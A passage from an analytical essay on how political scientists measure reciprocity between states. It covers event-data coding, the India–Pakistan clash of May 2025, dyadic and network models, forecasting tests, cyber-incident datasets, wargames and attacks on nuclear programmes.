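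ICBe can also record one event inside another, such as one state's offer to remove its missiles if the other removes its own. This lets researchers distinguish a conditional offer from a concession. Recording thoughts should also help them study anticipation, because they can check whether a government had learned of an attack before mobilising.

Coders often disagreed. For any label that one coder applied, 31 per cent of the other novices and 65 per cent of the other experts chose the same one. Agreement rose to 73 per cent after Douglass and colleagues screened out labels with too little support. Sometimes one coder saw a threat to do something where another saw a promise not to do it. Such disagreements matter little for a history of the crisis but a great deal for measuring reciprocity, because a threat is hostile and a promise is cooperative.

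Douglass and colleagues tested how fully and accurately ICBe describes crises, not whether states reciprocate. There appears to be no published estimate of reciprocity from ICBe. Any such estimate would have to allow for what the narratives leave out. Historians omit most of what happened and tend to keep the acts that explain later ones, so unanswered provocations are more likely to be missing. In the Cuban case, the ICB narrative contains 17 of the 51 details that Douglass and colleagues found repeatedly in 2,020 other documents.

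ICBe avoids some absurd errors in machine-coded news data. ICEWS, for example, contains 263 events from 1995 to 2019 labelled as detonating nuclear weapons, although no state used one against another in that period.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how hard the moves can be to code, even when the whole world is watching. The main acts were:

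| Date (2025) | Act | What the governments said |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir | India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement |
| 23 April | India suspends a treaty on sharing river water and closes the main land crossing | India: a response to Pahalgam |
| 24 April | Pakistan closes its airspace to Indian airlines and suspends trade | Pakistan: a response to India's measures |
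| From the night of 24 April | Troops exchange fire across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir | Each accused the other of unprovoked firing |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir | India: a response to Pahalgam, aimed at militants. Pakistan: an unprovoked attack that killed civilians |
| 7 May | Pakistan shoots down Indian aircraft and shells Indian-administered Kashmir | Pakistan: self-defence |
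| Nights of 7 and 8 May | India reports waves of Pakistani drones, and missiles on the first night | Pakistan denied these attacks |
| 8 May | India attacks air-defence sites in Pakistan, including one at Lahore | India: a response to the previous night. Pakistan: further aggression |
| 10 May, early hours | India fires missiles at Pakistani air bases | India: a response to attacks that night. Pakistan: a new attack |
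| 10 May | Pakistan attacks Indian air bases and other military sites | Pakistan: a response to the strikes on its bases |
| 10 May, late afternoon | A ceasefire takes effect | Both governments confirmed it |

India carried out three rounds of strikes, on 7, 8 and 10 May. India described all three as responses, but Pakistan disputed this in each case. Coders would therefore get an Indian response rate of 100 per cent if they relied only on India's account, and zero if they relied only on Pakistan's.

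They could also disagree about who started the crisis. The MIE events data leave out non-state actors, so the Pahalgam attack would not count unless coders attributed it to the Pakistani state. Suspending a treaty is not a military act, so the first military event would be the firing across the Line of Control. If coders believed India's account, Pakistan would be the initiator. If they could not tell who had fired first, they would record a clash and enter India as the initiator, only because its code number (750) is lower than Pakistan's (770).

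The ICB approach records a separate crisis for each state. India's would probably begin with the Pahalgam attack, which makes the strikes of 7 May a violent response to a violent trigger. Pakistan's could begin with those strikes, or earlier, when Pakistan came to expect them. The data can therefore list the same strikes as both India's response and Pakistan's trigger.

A time limit like the 48 hours used for Gaza would also cut the strikes of 7 May off from Pahalgam, 15 days earlier.

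How quickly Pakistan responded, and how much it tolerated first, depends on whether it launched the disputed drones. If India's reports are right, Pakistan attacked military sites in India within a day. If Pakistan's denial is right, it limited itself to air defence and shelling for three days, and attacked Indian bases only after India had hit Pakistani ones. Shooting down the Indian aircraft might not count as a response, since Gibler and Miller do not record fighting off an attack as a separate act.

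Leng's *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (2000) examines what rival states, including India and Pakistan, learn from repeated crises. India's more recent operations raise the same question. After an attack on an Indian army base in 2016, India said that its troops had raided militant camps across the Line of Control. After a bombing in 2019, it sent aircraft to strike a site inside Pakistan. In 2025 it struck nine sites, then air bases. Indian leaders may have escalated because they thought that each earlier operation had failed to deter attacks. But India had also acquired better missiles and drones by 2025, so it could do more at less risk to its pilots.

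Pakistan denied that India's 2016 raid had taken place and did not openly retaliate, but it answered India's 2019 strike with air strikes of its own the next day. As of 6 May 2025, these were the two most recent precedents for how Pakistan would respond to an Indian attack. Neither involved an attack on Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which India hit on 7 May for the first time since the 1971 war.

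## Models of all country pairs and their forecasts

Studies of famous rivals cannot show how common reciprocity is, because researchers chose those rivals for their eventful relations. Some 190 states make about 18,000 pairs, and machine-coded news data let researchers study every pair with enough recorded events. Modeling so many pairs captures less detail about each one, because researchers have to assume that most pairs work in similar ways.

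### Reconstructing one state's record from another's

Frank and colleagues (2018) searched ICEWS data from 1995 to 2015 for pairs of countries that influence each other. For each directed dyad, they averaged the Goldstein scores of each day's events. They filled days without data by drawing a straight line between the recorded scores on either side. They dropped series with gaps of more than 100 days and countries with data on fewer than half of all days.

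Their method, convergent cross mapping, works backwards from effect to cause. If A's conduct influences B's, it should be possible to reconstruct A's record from B's. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take B's daily scores over a 200-day period.
2. Find the 201 other dates at which B's previous 200 days looked most similar.
3. Average A's scores on those dates, giving the closest matches the most weight. This is the reconstructed score for A.
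4. Repeat for every date, and correlate the reconstructed series with A's actual one.

In a smaller example with two-day histories, three matches are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from B's current history, and A scored −4, −2 and 0 on those dates. The weights are proportional to e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, or 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after scaling to sum to 1, so the reconstructed score is about −3.2.

Frank and colleagues counted a correlation of 0.25 or more as influence. For example, American behaviour toward Saudi Arabia, reconstructed from the Saudi record, correlates with the actual series at 0.42. The correlation in the other direction is 0.15, so by this test the United States influenced Saudi Arabia but not the reverse. Frank and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if both directions reached 0.25, and found 47 such pairs, including Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United Kingdom.

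Frank and colleagues then compared the reciprocating pairs with the others over the one, three and seven days after an act. The reciprocating pairs were more likely to cooperate after cooperation and to clash after a clash. They also cooperated more than other pairs in the days after a clash, which the researchers interpret as forgiveness. The researchers conclude that reciprocity is a widespread mechanism of international cooperation, and that their count of 47 reciprocating pairs is a lower bound because the method can miss pairs that interact only occasionally.

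### Is it really reciprocity?

The number of reciprocating pairs depends heavily on the cut-off, which comes from earlier work on noisy data in other fields. The supplement to the paper lists 103 pairs with statistically confident estimates in both directions. Of these, 65 pass at a cut-off of 0.20, 50 at 0.25 and 38 at 0.30. (The paper does not explain why it reports 47 instead of 50.) Several of the rivalries that matter most to policymakers fail the test, as these figures from Frank and colleagues show:

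| Pair | Influence of first on second | Influence of second on first |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| United States and Iran | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| United States and Russia | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| India and Pakistan | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Tanzania and Kenya | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Latvia and Lithuania | 0.69 | 0.63 |

It would be strange if Latvia and Lithuania reciprocated several times as strongly as India and Pakistan. How Frank and colleagues filled gaps in the data may explain part of the difference. If A scored −2 and then +2 forty days later, with no records in between, the filled-in scores rise by 0.1 a day. The best matches for B's history on a given date may then be the dates just before and after it, when A's filled-in score was almost the same. The reconstruction would succeed even if B had ignored A. Frank and colleagues repeated the analysis with curves instead of straight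 lines, but curves are just as smooth.

Lasting changes in a relationship can look like reciprocity in this test, as they can in a VAR. Take the earlier example of two states that have ten good years and then ten bad ones without ever responding to each other, and suppose that their daily scores average half a standard deviation above normal in the good decade and half a standard deviation below it in the bad one. B's 200-day histories from the bad decade mostly match others from that decade, when A was hostile too. The reconstructed series would correlate with A's actual one at about 0.44, well above the cut-off. As a check, Frank and colleagues shuffled the dates of one series, and the correlations fell below 0.1. But shuffling removes lasting changes as well as responses, so the check cannot show which of them produced the correlations. The researchers also counted pairs within five-year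 periods, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Judging by what follows each act, these pairs seem mostly to respond in kind. However, the published rates seem to cover all interactions between the two countries, so if A clashes with B on Monday and again on Tuesday, that would count as a clash following a clash even though B has done nothing. The rates could therefore reflect countries repeating their own behaviour as well as reciprocity. Joint meetings may matter too, since shared influence was somewhat higher in pairs with a larger share of verbal cooperation (a correlation of 0.18) and lower in those with more verbal conflict (−0.26).

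Two states with a low score may still be responding to each other. Frank and colleagues note that the link between the two series will be weaker if a state waits for several provocations before retaliating. In busy pairs such as the United States and China, routine statements can also hide a serious exchange in the daily average. The study shows that many pairs' records move together in a way that chance cannot explain. It is much weaker evidence that reciprocity is the cause, or that reciprocity is common among the thousands of pairs with too little data to test.

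### Allowing for third parties

Frank and colleagues studied each pair separately. A single VAR could include every pair, but 50 countries make 2,450 directed dyads, and with one lag the model would need about six million coefficients. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* reduces this number by using two 50-by-50 tables. One describes how much each country's acts follow those of each other country, and the other describes how much the treatment each country receives follows the treatment others receive. The model adds three effects that are the same for all pairs: inertia, reciprocity and transitivity (the tendency of two countries that both deal with a third to deal with each other).

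The data are monthly ICEWS counts for the 50 largest economies from 2001 to 2014, split into verbal and material acts. Inertia was the strongest effect for both cooperation and conflict. Reciprocity was clearly positive throughout and in several cases about as strong as inertia. Countries also responded to verbal acts with material ones and vice versa, a pattern that a study of military events alone would miss. Transitivity had no detectable effect on conflict and only a small one on verbal cooperation.

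Third parties can still matter to conflict. In a later paper, *Influence Networks in International Relations*, the same researchers (Minhas, Hoff and Ward 2017) modelled one country's influence on another as depending on whether they are allies, how much they trade, how far apart they are and how often they express a wish to cooperate. They fitted the model to monthly counts of material conflict from 2005 to 2012. Countries tended to start or step up conflict with states that their allies had been fighting the month before. A state that attacks one member of an alliance may therefore face hostility from several, and a model of only the two original parties would miss most of it. The estimated effect of direct retaliation was positive but imprecise.

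A different approach separates what is particular to a pair from what is typical of each country. Westveld and Hoff (2011), in *A Mixed Effects Model for Longitudinal Relational and Network Data*, split the tendency of country i to start a dispute with country j in year t into four parts:

tendency = known factors + s(i, t) + r(j, t) + g(i, j, t)

Known factors include distance, trade and alliances. The term s measures how often i starts disputes with any country, r measures how often other countries start disputes with j, and g is what the other terms leave unexplained for that pair. Without s and r, two quarrelsome countries could appear to reciprocate when each was starting disputes with many countries.

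Westveld and Hoff applied the model to militarised disputes among 17 states, mostly in the Middle East but including the United States, from 1991 to 2000. Within a year, the leftover tendencies of the two sides correlated at 0.68 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.96). The effect of one side's leftover tendency on the other's in the following year was 0.19 (interval −0.03 to 0.92). That interval allows for anything from no carry-over to a very strong one, so the result does not show that retaliation ends within the year. The correlation within a year also does not show which side acted first.

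A clearer pattern was that a state often targeted in one year tended to start more disputes the next (coefficient 0.25, 0.07 to 0.47), though these could be with any other state. Being attacked may make a state more aggressive in general, or its region may be getting more violent. A study of one pair would record only the disputes aimed at the original attacker.

### Modelling the next event

Relational event models give every directed dyad a rate of producing events that changes with what has happened so far, instead of adding events up by month or year. In *Networks Evolving Step by Step* (2009), Ulrik Brandes, Jürgen Lerner and Tom Snijders modelled separately how often political actors interact and whether they do so in a hostile or friendly way. This separation helps in studying reciprocity because an attack may lead to more contact of every kind, including talks, without making the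 average act more hostile. They used the model to test reciprocity and other ideas, such as the enemy of an enemy being a friend.

Lakdawala, Leenders and Mulder (2025), in *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal*, applied a relational event model to 2,887 dispute events among 113 countries from 1946 to 2012. Their model sorts directed dyads into classes and estimates separate effects for each class. It measures reciprocity both by how often the target has started disputes with the initiating state in the past and by how recently it has done so compared with that state's other attackers. Standard errors are in brackets.

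| Share of dyads | Share of disputes | Inertia | Reciprocity, past frequency | Reciprocity, recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | −4.05 (0.62) | 4.03 (0.39) | 0.93 (0.19) |
| 35% | 25% | 0.59 (0.35) | 3.28 (0.30) | 1.18 (0.18) |
| 2% | 32% | 2.37 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.14) |
| 60% | 23% | 0.20 (0.25) | 1.01 (0.30) | 0.88 (0.18) |

In every class of country pairs, a state is between 2.3 and 3.3 times as likely, other things being equal, to start a dispute with its most recent attacker as with a country that has never attacked it. The effect of how often the other country has attacked in the past varies far more between classes. It is indistinguishable from zero in the class where inertia is strongest, which contains 2 per cent of pairs but almost a third of disputes. An average over all pairs would therefore overstate this kind of reciprocity for the states that fight most often.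 All these effects concern new disputes, so a target that retaliates within the same dispute does not count as reciprocating.

Both of these models depend on an assumption about how long past events matter. Brandes and colleagues halve an event's weight each time a fixed period passes. Mark Crescenzi and Andrew Enterline had used a similar idea in *Time Remembered* (2001), which scores the history of each pair of states. Conflict lowers the score, cooperation raises it, and both effects fade if nothing new happens. With a hypothetical half-life of five years, a dispute worth −10 would count as −5 after five years and −2.5 after ten. Two states that had one such dispute five years ago and another ten years ago would therefore score −7.5.

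This kind of score can cover decades, while most VARs look back only a few months. But it combines what both states did, so a poor score predicts conflict without showing who will respond to whom. In *Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (2007), Crescenzi added how a state had treated other countries and found that a record of hostility toward them also made conflict with that state more likely. Governments may therefore act on hostility that was never aimed at them, which a response coefficient for the pair would not capture.

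### Equal totals without any response

States often send each other about as many friendly acts as they receive. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* plots monthly verbal cooperation from the United States to China and from China to the United States, and the two lines almost coincide. The paper explains that the acts either happen together or receive an almost immediate reply. Monthly counts cannot distinguish between these two very different possibilities.

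A model with no responses at all can produce the same pattern. Jian, Cao and Ward (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes*, studied cooperative ICEWS events among 60 major economies from 1995 to 2022. They combine the events in both directions of each pair, and say that the data support treating the two directions as symmetric. The model places countries on a map that changes over time, and sets the rate of events between i and j at time t as:

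log rate = activity of i + activity of j − (distance between i and j at time t)²

If 1,000 events between two countries each had an equal chance of going in either direction, and no event made any later event more likely, the total for each direction would usually be between 469 and 531. The totals would be almost equal even though neither country had responded to the other.

The two series would also rise and fall together as the countries moved closer or further apart, which can make a test that uses lags detect a response where there is none. Suppose the closeness of two countries keeps nine-tenths of its value from month to month, and each country's monthly score reflects this closeness plus an equal amount of random variation. A VAR with one lag would estimate both inertia and the response coefficient at 0.3 for each country, although the true response is zero. The same problem could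 inflate the reciprocity estimates in the network models.

Totals also don't show timing. Jian and colleagues point out that the pairs Israel–United Arab Emirates, Japan–South Korea, and United States–China have comparable totals but very different histories, some with sudden starts or repeated bursts.

### Do reciprocity terms improve forecasts?

If states respond to each other, knowing what A did last month should improve a forecast of what B will do next. A fair test compares that forecast with one that repeats last month's score and with one from a model that uses only B's own past. The example of states A and B from the section on estimating responses shows why both comparisons are needed. B has an inertia of 0.4 and a response coefficient of 0.3, and both states receive random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.

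| Forecast of B's next score | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Repeat B's last score | 1.23 |
| Always predict B's normal level | 1.22 |
| Use B's last score and its usual return toward normal | 1.06 |
| Also use A's last score | 1.00 |

The full model's forecast error is 18 per cent lower than that of a forecast that B will simply repeat its previous behaviour, but most of that gain comes from accounting for B's tendency to return to normal. Adding A's behaviour reduces the remaining error by only 6 per cent, even though B returns half of the hostility it receives over a whole exchange. Reciprocity can therefore be substantial even if it improves forecasts only slightly. The 6 per cent figure also understates how much A's behaviour helps predict B's after a major act. If A carries out an attack scored at −10 when relations are otherwise normal, a forecast based only on B's own past misses B's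 expected reply by 3 points, about three times the typical error.

None of the network or relational event studies above makes both comparisons for reciprocity.

| Study | Data held back | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Relax, Tensors Are Here* | None | No other model |
| Westveld and Hoff | A random quarter of yearly trade figures | The same model without links over time, links between countries, or either |
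| Minhas and colleagues | Random months, then the last two to five periods | A standard regression and boosted decision trees |
| Lakdawala and colleagues | None | The same model with different numbers of classes |

In Westveld and Hoff's test, which used trade among 58 countries rather than disputes, a country's own past improved predictions more than links between countries did. Without links over time or between countries, the mean squared error was 14.1. Adding only links between countries reduced it to 9.9, adding only links over time reduced it to 5.6, and adding both reduced it to 4.7. Reciprocity is only one of the links between countries, so its own contribution may be very small. The test was also easier than forecasting, because the model could fill a gap in 1990 using figures from 1991.

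Minhas and colleagues come closest to a real test of forecasting, since they predicted both random months and the end of their data. Their network model did better than both alternatives on every measure. But the standard regression had similar terms except for the network ones, so the improvement probably comes from the influence of third parties. This is good evidence that alliances and other ties help predict conflict, but it provides little evidence about retaliation between two states.

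Lakdawala and colleagues measure how often the dyad that actually had a dispute was among the 1 per cent that the model rated most likely. This share rose from 36 per cent with one class to 54 per cent with four. With 113 countries, the top 1 per cent contains about 127 directed dyads. A list of the dyads with the most disputes in the previous decade might do nearly as well, because disputes are so concentrated among a few rivals.

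The 2026 model has no reciprocity term to test. In simulations, Jian and colleagues fitted it to the first nine-tenths of the period and predicted the rest by either leaving each country at its last position on the map or letting it continue in the same direction. The first method continues each pair's latest estimated rate of events, so good predictions from it would be evidence of persistence in relations rather than reciprocity.

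Patrick Brandt, John Freeman and Philip Schrodt have published forecasts before the events, as did the political scientists who forecast Serbian behaviour in Kosovo. In *Real Time, Time Series Forecasting of Inter- and Intra-State Political Conflict* (2011), they predicted that material conflict between Israelis and Palestinians would be higher in 2010 than in 2009. Their VAR can switch between sets of coefficients, because the pattern might change when a conflict moves from a calm phase to a violent one. *Evaluating Forecasts of Political Conflict Dynamics* (2014) compared several models' forecasts of conflict between China and Taiwan, and a non-linear VAR did best. It may have done best because it allows the pattern to change, so the result does not show how much reciprocity itself improves the forecasts.

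The 2014 paper also argues against judging forecasts only by their average error. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of retaliating with an act scored at −10 and otherwise does nothing. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is −1, an outcome that never happens. Its root-mean-square error is 3.0, compared with 3.2 for a forecast of no retaliation, so a forecaster who knows the exact odds looks barely better than one who ignores the possibility of retaliation.

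## Cyber attacks, sabotage and strikes on weapons programmes

Event data miss many cyber attacks and acts of sabotage because attackers usually stay silent and victims often do too. Researchers have therefore combined lists of publicly known operations with wargames and surveys about hypothetical ones. The evidence on attacks on weapons programmes comes almost entirely from histories of a few famous cases.

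### How often states answer in kind

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began the main list of cyber operations between rival states, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID). In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018), they complained that alarming claims based on very few observations dominated the debate. DCID counts a whole campaign as one operation, even if it included thousands of break-ins. Coders sort operations into espionage, disruption and degradation. A typical disruption is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Degradation damages or destroys part of the target's network or what the network controls.

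*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, used version 1.5 of the data to measure how often states retaliate. Of 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, 89 (33 per cent) met a cyber response from the target within a year. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and another 25 were American counter-attacks against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. All other states together went beyond a minor response only ten times. Responses were usually no more severe than the original operation.

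Valeriano and Jensen conclude that cyber attacks "do not beget attacks", but the rate they report counts only cyber replies. The Modern War Institute describes how Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause after a destructive Iranian cyber operation in 2022. A count of cyber replies would record no response. A list of cyber incidents alone can also make a reply look like a first move. Jensen and Valeriano note in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019) that Russia answered Turkey's shooting down of a Russian jet in 2015 partly with denial-of-service attacks. The United States answered Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019 with a cyber operation.

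The one-year limit can raise the measured retaliation rate, because it is hard to tell a response from an operation that would have happened anyway. A state that hacked its rival at random about once every two and a half years, whatever the rival did, would appear to retaliate within a year 33 per cent of the time.

Version 2.0 of DCID, released in 2022, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent disruption and 10.7 per cent (about 46 incidents) degradation. A low rate of retaliation for espionage is not surprising, because governments all spy on each other and usually respond to a discovered spy by closing the breach. That rate shows little about how a state would react to the destruction of something it values. No incident scores above 6 on DCID's ten-point severity scale, where 10 means mass death. The Modern War Institute announcement of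 the new version gives no updated response rate.

Newer collections are larger. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Riedel and Runge (2025) used it to test whether past incidents help forecast later ones, as past battles do for physical conflict. Such a pattern would not by itself show that states reciprocate, because inertia alone could produce it.

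### Relations after a cyber incident

In *The Impact of Cyber Conflict on International Interactions*, Maness and Valeriano took the cyber incidents from their own list and used weekly news-based event data to measure conflict and cooperation between the two states. Unlike a cyber-only count, this would pick up a reply such as Albania's expulsion of diplomats as well as a counter-hack. Denial of service, technically among the crudest methods, was the only one that detectably changed relations.

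One explanation is that denial-of-service attacks are visible at once. A website goes down, customers complain, and the government has to react in public. Victims of espionage may not discover it for months, so response times should not be measured from the date of the intrusion. For example, hackers whom Washington later identified as Russian intelligence began distributing a doctored SolarWinds software update in March 2020. A security company exposed the operation in December, and the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats the following April. That response came four months after the exposure but 13 months after the first doctored update, so a one-year limit counted from the intrusion would miss it.

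Studies disagree about whether cyber incidents lead to military threats. Valeriano, in *Cyber Spillover*, found that states mostly avoid turning a cyber dispute into a physical one. Mauslein, in *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, found that stealing digital information may provoke a low-level threat or military action from the victim. Mauslein also argues that such theft makes a bargain more likely because each side then knows more about the other. If so, the theft could make war less likely even as it raises the chance of a minor clash.

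### Hackers and soldiers in Ukraine and Syria

A war provides many more events than a peacetime rivalry. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017; journal version 2019) collected 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 acts of violence from the conflict in eastern Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. They fitted a daily VAR to four series, covering each side's violence and cyber attacks. The main analysis covers the 281 days of heaviest fighting, from 11 May 2014 to 15 February 2015.

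On the ground, the two sides clearly reciprocated. Rebel violence rose immediately after an unexpected increase in government violence, while the government's response peaked after about two days, perhaps because of indecision in the Ukrainian command. After 30 days, government violence accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel violence for 7 per cent of the variation in government violence. Cyber attacks by either side accounted for at most about 2 per cent. Cyber attacks and the fighting did not help predict each other, and neither side's hackers responded detectably to the other's.

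Kostyuk and Zhukov tried all 24 possible orders of the four series and got the same result whichever side they assumed moved first. The result also held when they used only Russian or only Ukrainian news sources. The timing of cyber attacks was again independent of the fighting in Syria, in data covering 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016.

But a daily VAR can miss a slow reply, such as one described in the study's interviews. Eugene Dokukin, who led the main group of pro-Ukrainian hackers, said he founded it in March 2014 in response to Russian cyber attacks. The group's own attacks became visible only in May, once volunteers had joined. By Dokukin's account, the group was retaliating in kind after a two-month delay, and its retaliation began before or just as the main sample did.

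Most of the attacks were also low-level, and many came from volunteers whom the Ukrainian security service declined to work with. Kostyuk and Zhukov left out three long-running malware and espionage campaigns because their intensity did not vary from day to day. The findings therefore apply better to skirmishes between hackers than to sabotage that a government has planned for years.

Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the earlier result with far more capable attackers. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) noted that Russian cyber attacks fell well short of predictions, and argued that cyber and conventional conflict do not directly cause each other. A Carnegie Endowment paper judged that disruptive cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage afterwards. Both papers fit the earlier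 result, although neither measures whether Ukraine or Russia retaliated for particular operations.

### Wargames and surveys

Researchers can use experiments to study reactions to attacks that have never happened, and to change one feature of an attack while holding the rest constant. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described the same damage to American respondents but varied whether a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack had caused it. Fewer people supported retaliation when it was a cyber attack. According to Good Authority, respondents were reluctant to use force even after a cyber attack that killed thousands, but not after a physical attack that killed as many.

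The reason for the difference is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later article on covert attacks, points out that people react psychologically to cyber terrorism much as they do to conventional terrorism. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave 2023) found that Americans support answering a cyber attack in kind, and become willing to escalate as casualties and economic damage rise. This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result, because someone can favour hacking the attacker and still oppose bombing it.

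In the Atlantic Council survey, people in three countries advised an imaginary state, Green, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The crisis began with a cyber incident for some respondents but not others, and only some could choose cyber responses. The table combines all four versions.

| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (993) | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
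| Russia (1,000) | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel (1,000) | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Jensen and Valeriano infer that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis, partly because Russians who had cyber options chose to de-escalate more often (53.4 per cent) than those who did not (48.6 per cent). That difference of 4.8 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to +11, so it could easily be due to chance. The Institute for Defense Analyses objected more generally that these surveys and simulations were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis.

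The evidence for a low rate of escalation is stronger, but that rate too depends on the scenario. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an 800-person survey about a murkier conflict involving companies, hackers and a weak state. Respondents chose to limit escalation only about 43 per cent of the time.

Wargames come closer to how governments decide, because teams argue over a crisis for hours. In games from 2011 to 2016 that Schneider analysed, American officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, because they feared that cyber attacks could lead to nuclear escalation. Real governments have been less cautious. In 2019, for example, the United States carried out a cyber operation against Iran instead of an air strike. This may be because the players had more destructive cyber weapons in mind or treated the game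 as a war from the start.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. They varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but some handed launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems. Teams that could hack their rival were the most aggressive, because they grew overconfident and planned attacks on its nuclear forces. There is no public set of attacks on nuclear command systems to study, so a list of past incidents could not have shown this.

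These results suggest that the calm recorded in DCID may not hold in a grave crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a Sino-American crisis could differ. Hackers have to enter a network long before they can attack it, and a state that finds them cannot tell whether they came to spy or to destroy. In peacetime the state may assume espionage, but in a crisis it may fear an imminent attack and use force first. Healey and Jervis (2020) similarly argue that whether cyber conflict escalates depends on geopolitical conditions.

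A weakness of experiments is that the organisers tell participants what happened, whereas governments often have to decide while they are still unsure who attacked them. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler varied how certain the attribution was in an experiment with 2,025 Americans. Support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain, although the size of the effect depended on which state was suspected. A survey that names the attacker will therefore tend to overstate support for retaliation after a real cyber attack.

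### Attacks on strategic programmes

Physical attacks on weapons programmes have often been easier to attribute. The table lists the best-known attacks since 1981 and marks suspected replies as such.

| Attack | Attribution | Reply, by domain and scale | Delay | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981: aircraft bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israel announced it the next day | Diplomatic: a complaint to the UN, which condemned the raid | 1 day | Lost the reactor; moved to secret uranium enrichment |
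| 6 September 2007: aircraft destroy a reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | Israel, which admitted it only in 2018 | Diplomatic: a complaint about violated airspace | Days | Ended, with no known attempt to rebuild |
| 2009–10: the Stuxnet computer worm breaks about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Most experts blame the US and Israel; neither has admitted it | None admitted. Suspected cyber: attacks on American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco | About 2 years after discovery, if these were replies | Slowed for some months, then recovered |
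| 11 April 2021: an explosion cuts the power at Natanz | Iran blamed Israel, which did not formally admit it | Nuclear: enrichment raised from 20 to 60%. Suspected military: an attack on an Israeli-owned ship | 2 days | Lost centrifuges but moved closer to weapons-grade uranium |
| 13 June 2025: strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, commanders and scientists | Israel, openly | Military: hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel over 12 days | Same day | Slowed (see next row) |
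| 22 June 2025: bombing of Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | US, openly | Military: 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar | 1 day | Set back one to two years by the Pentagon's estimate; Iran suspended co-operation with inspectors |
| 28 February 2026: strikes across Iran, including on its leadership | US and Israel, openly | Military: missiles and drones at Israel and American bases in the Gulf | Same day | Hard to separate from the effects of a wider war |

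Three of the seven attacks (43 per cent) drew an open military reply. The rate rises to five of seven (71 per cent) if the suspected cyber attacks and the ship are counted as replies, and to all seven if complaints and enrichment are counted too. Even if the seven were a random sample of all possible attacks, three open military replies would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 82 per cent.

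The seven cases are not a random sample. Five were attacks on Iran, whose replies in 2025 and 2026 drew on what it had learned from earlier ones. The attackers also chose when to strike, and Israel bombed Osirak while Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Famous attacks are more likely to make the list, which leaves out Iran's own bombing of Osirak in September 1980, which had little effect, and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr later in the same war. Adding these raids would change the rate, but nobody could say which replies were to the raids and which were simply part of the war. The Cato Institute paper mentions another candidate, American cyber operations to disrupt North Korean missile tests, which did not stop the programme or lead to escalation. There is no public list of when those operations took place, so a researcher could not match them to replies.

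Apart from Osirak, the open attacks in the table drew military replies and the unacknowledged ones did not, but this pattern has other possible causes. The open attacks on Iran were much larger than the covert ones and came later, after Iran had fired missiles directly at Israel in 2024. They also hit more than the nuclear programme, so Iran may have been responding to the deaths of its commanders as much as to the loss of its centrifuges. SIPRI (2026) cites Israel's June 2025 operations as an example of warfare that crosses from land, sea and air into cyberspace, outer space and information. Such warfare makes it even harder to pair one act with one reply.

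The scale of a reply is just as hard to reduce to a number. Iran said that it fired as many missiles at the base in Qatar as the United States had dropped bombs on its nuclear sites, which would make the response coefficient 1. But Iran had given advance warning, and the missiles killed nobody and did little damage, so a coefficient based on damage would be close to zero.

Some of the most important responses were not directed at the attacker. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Osirak raid led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, though by a slower technical route. Iraq's decision would not appear in event data as an act towards Israel. Iran's move to 60 per cent enrichment was public, but a coder would struggle to name its target, because Iran announced it to nuclear inspectors while negotiating with the United States and others. The data for a directed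 dyad can therefore show restraint while the attacked state expands the programme that the attacker wanted to stop.

### How secrecy distorts the count

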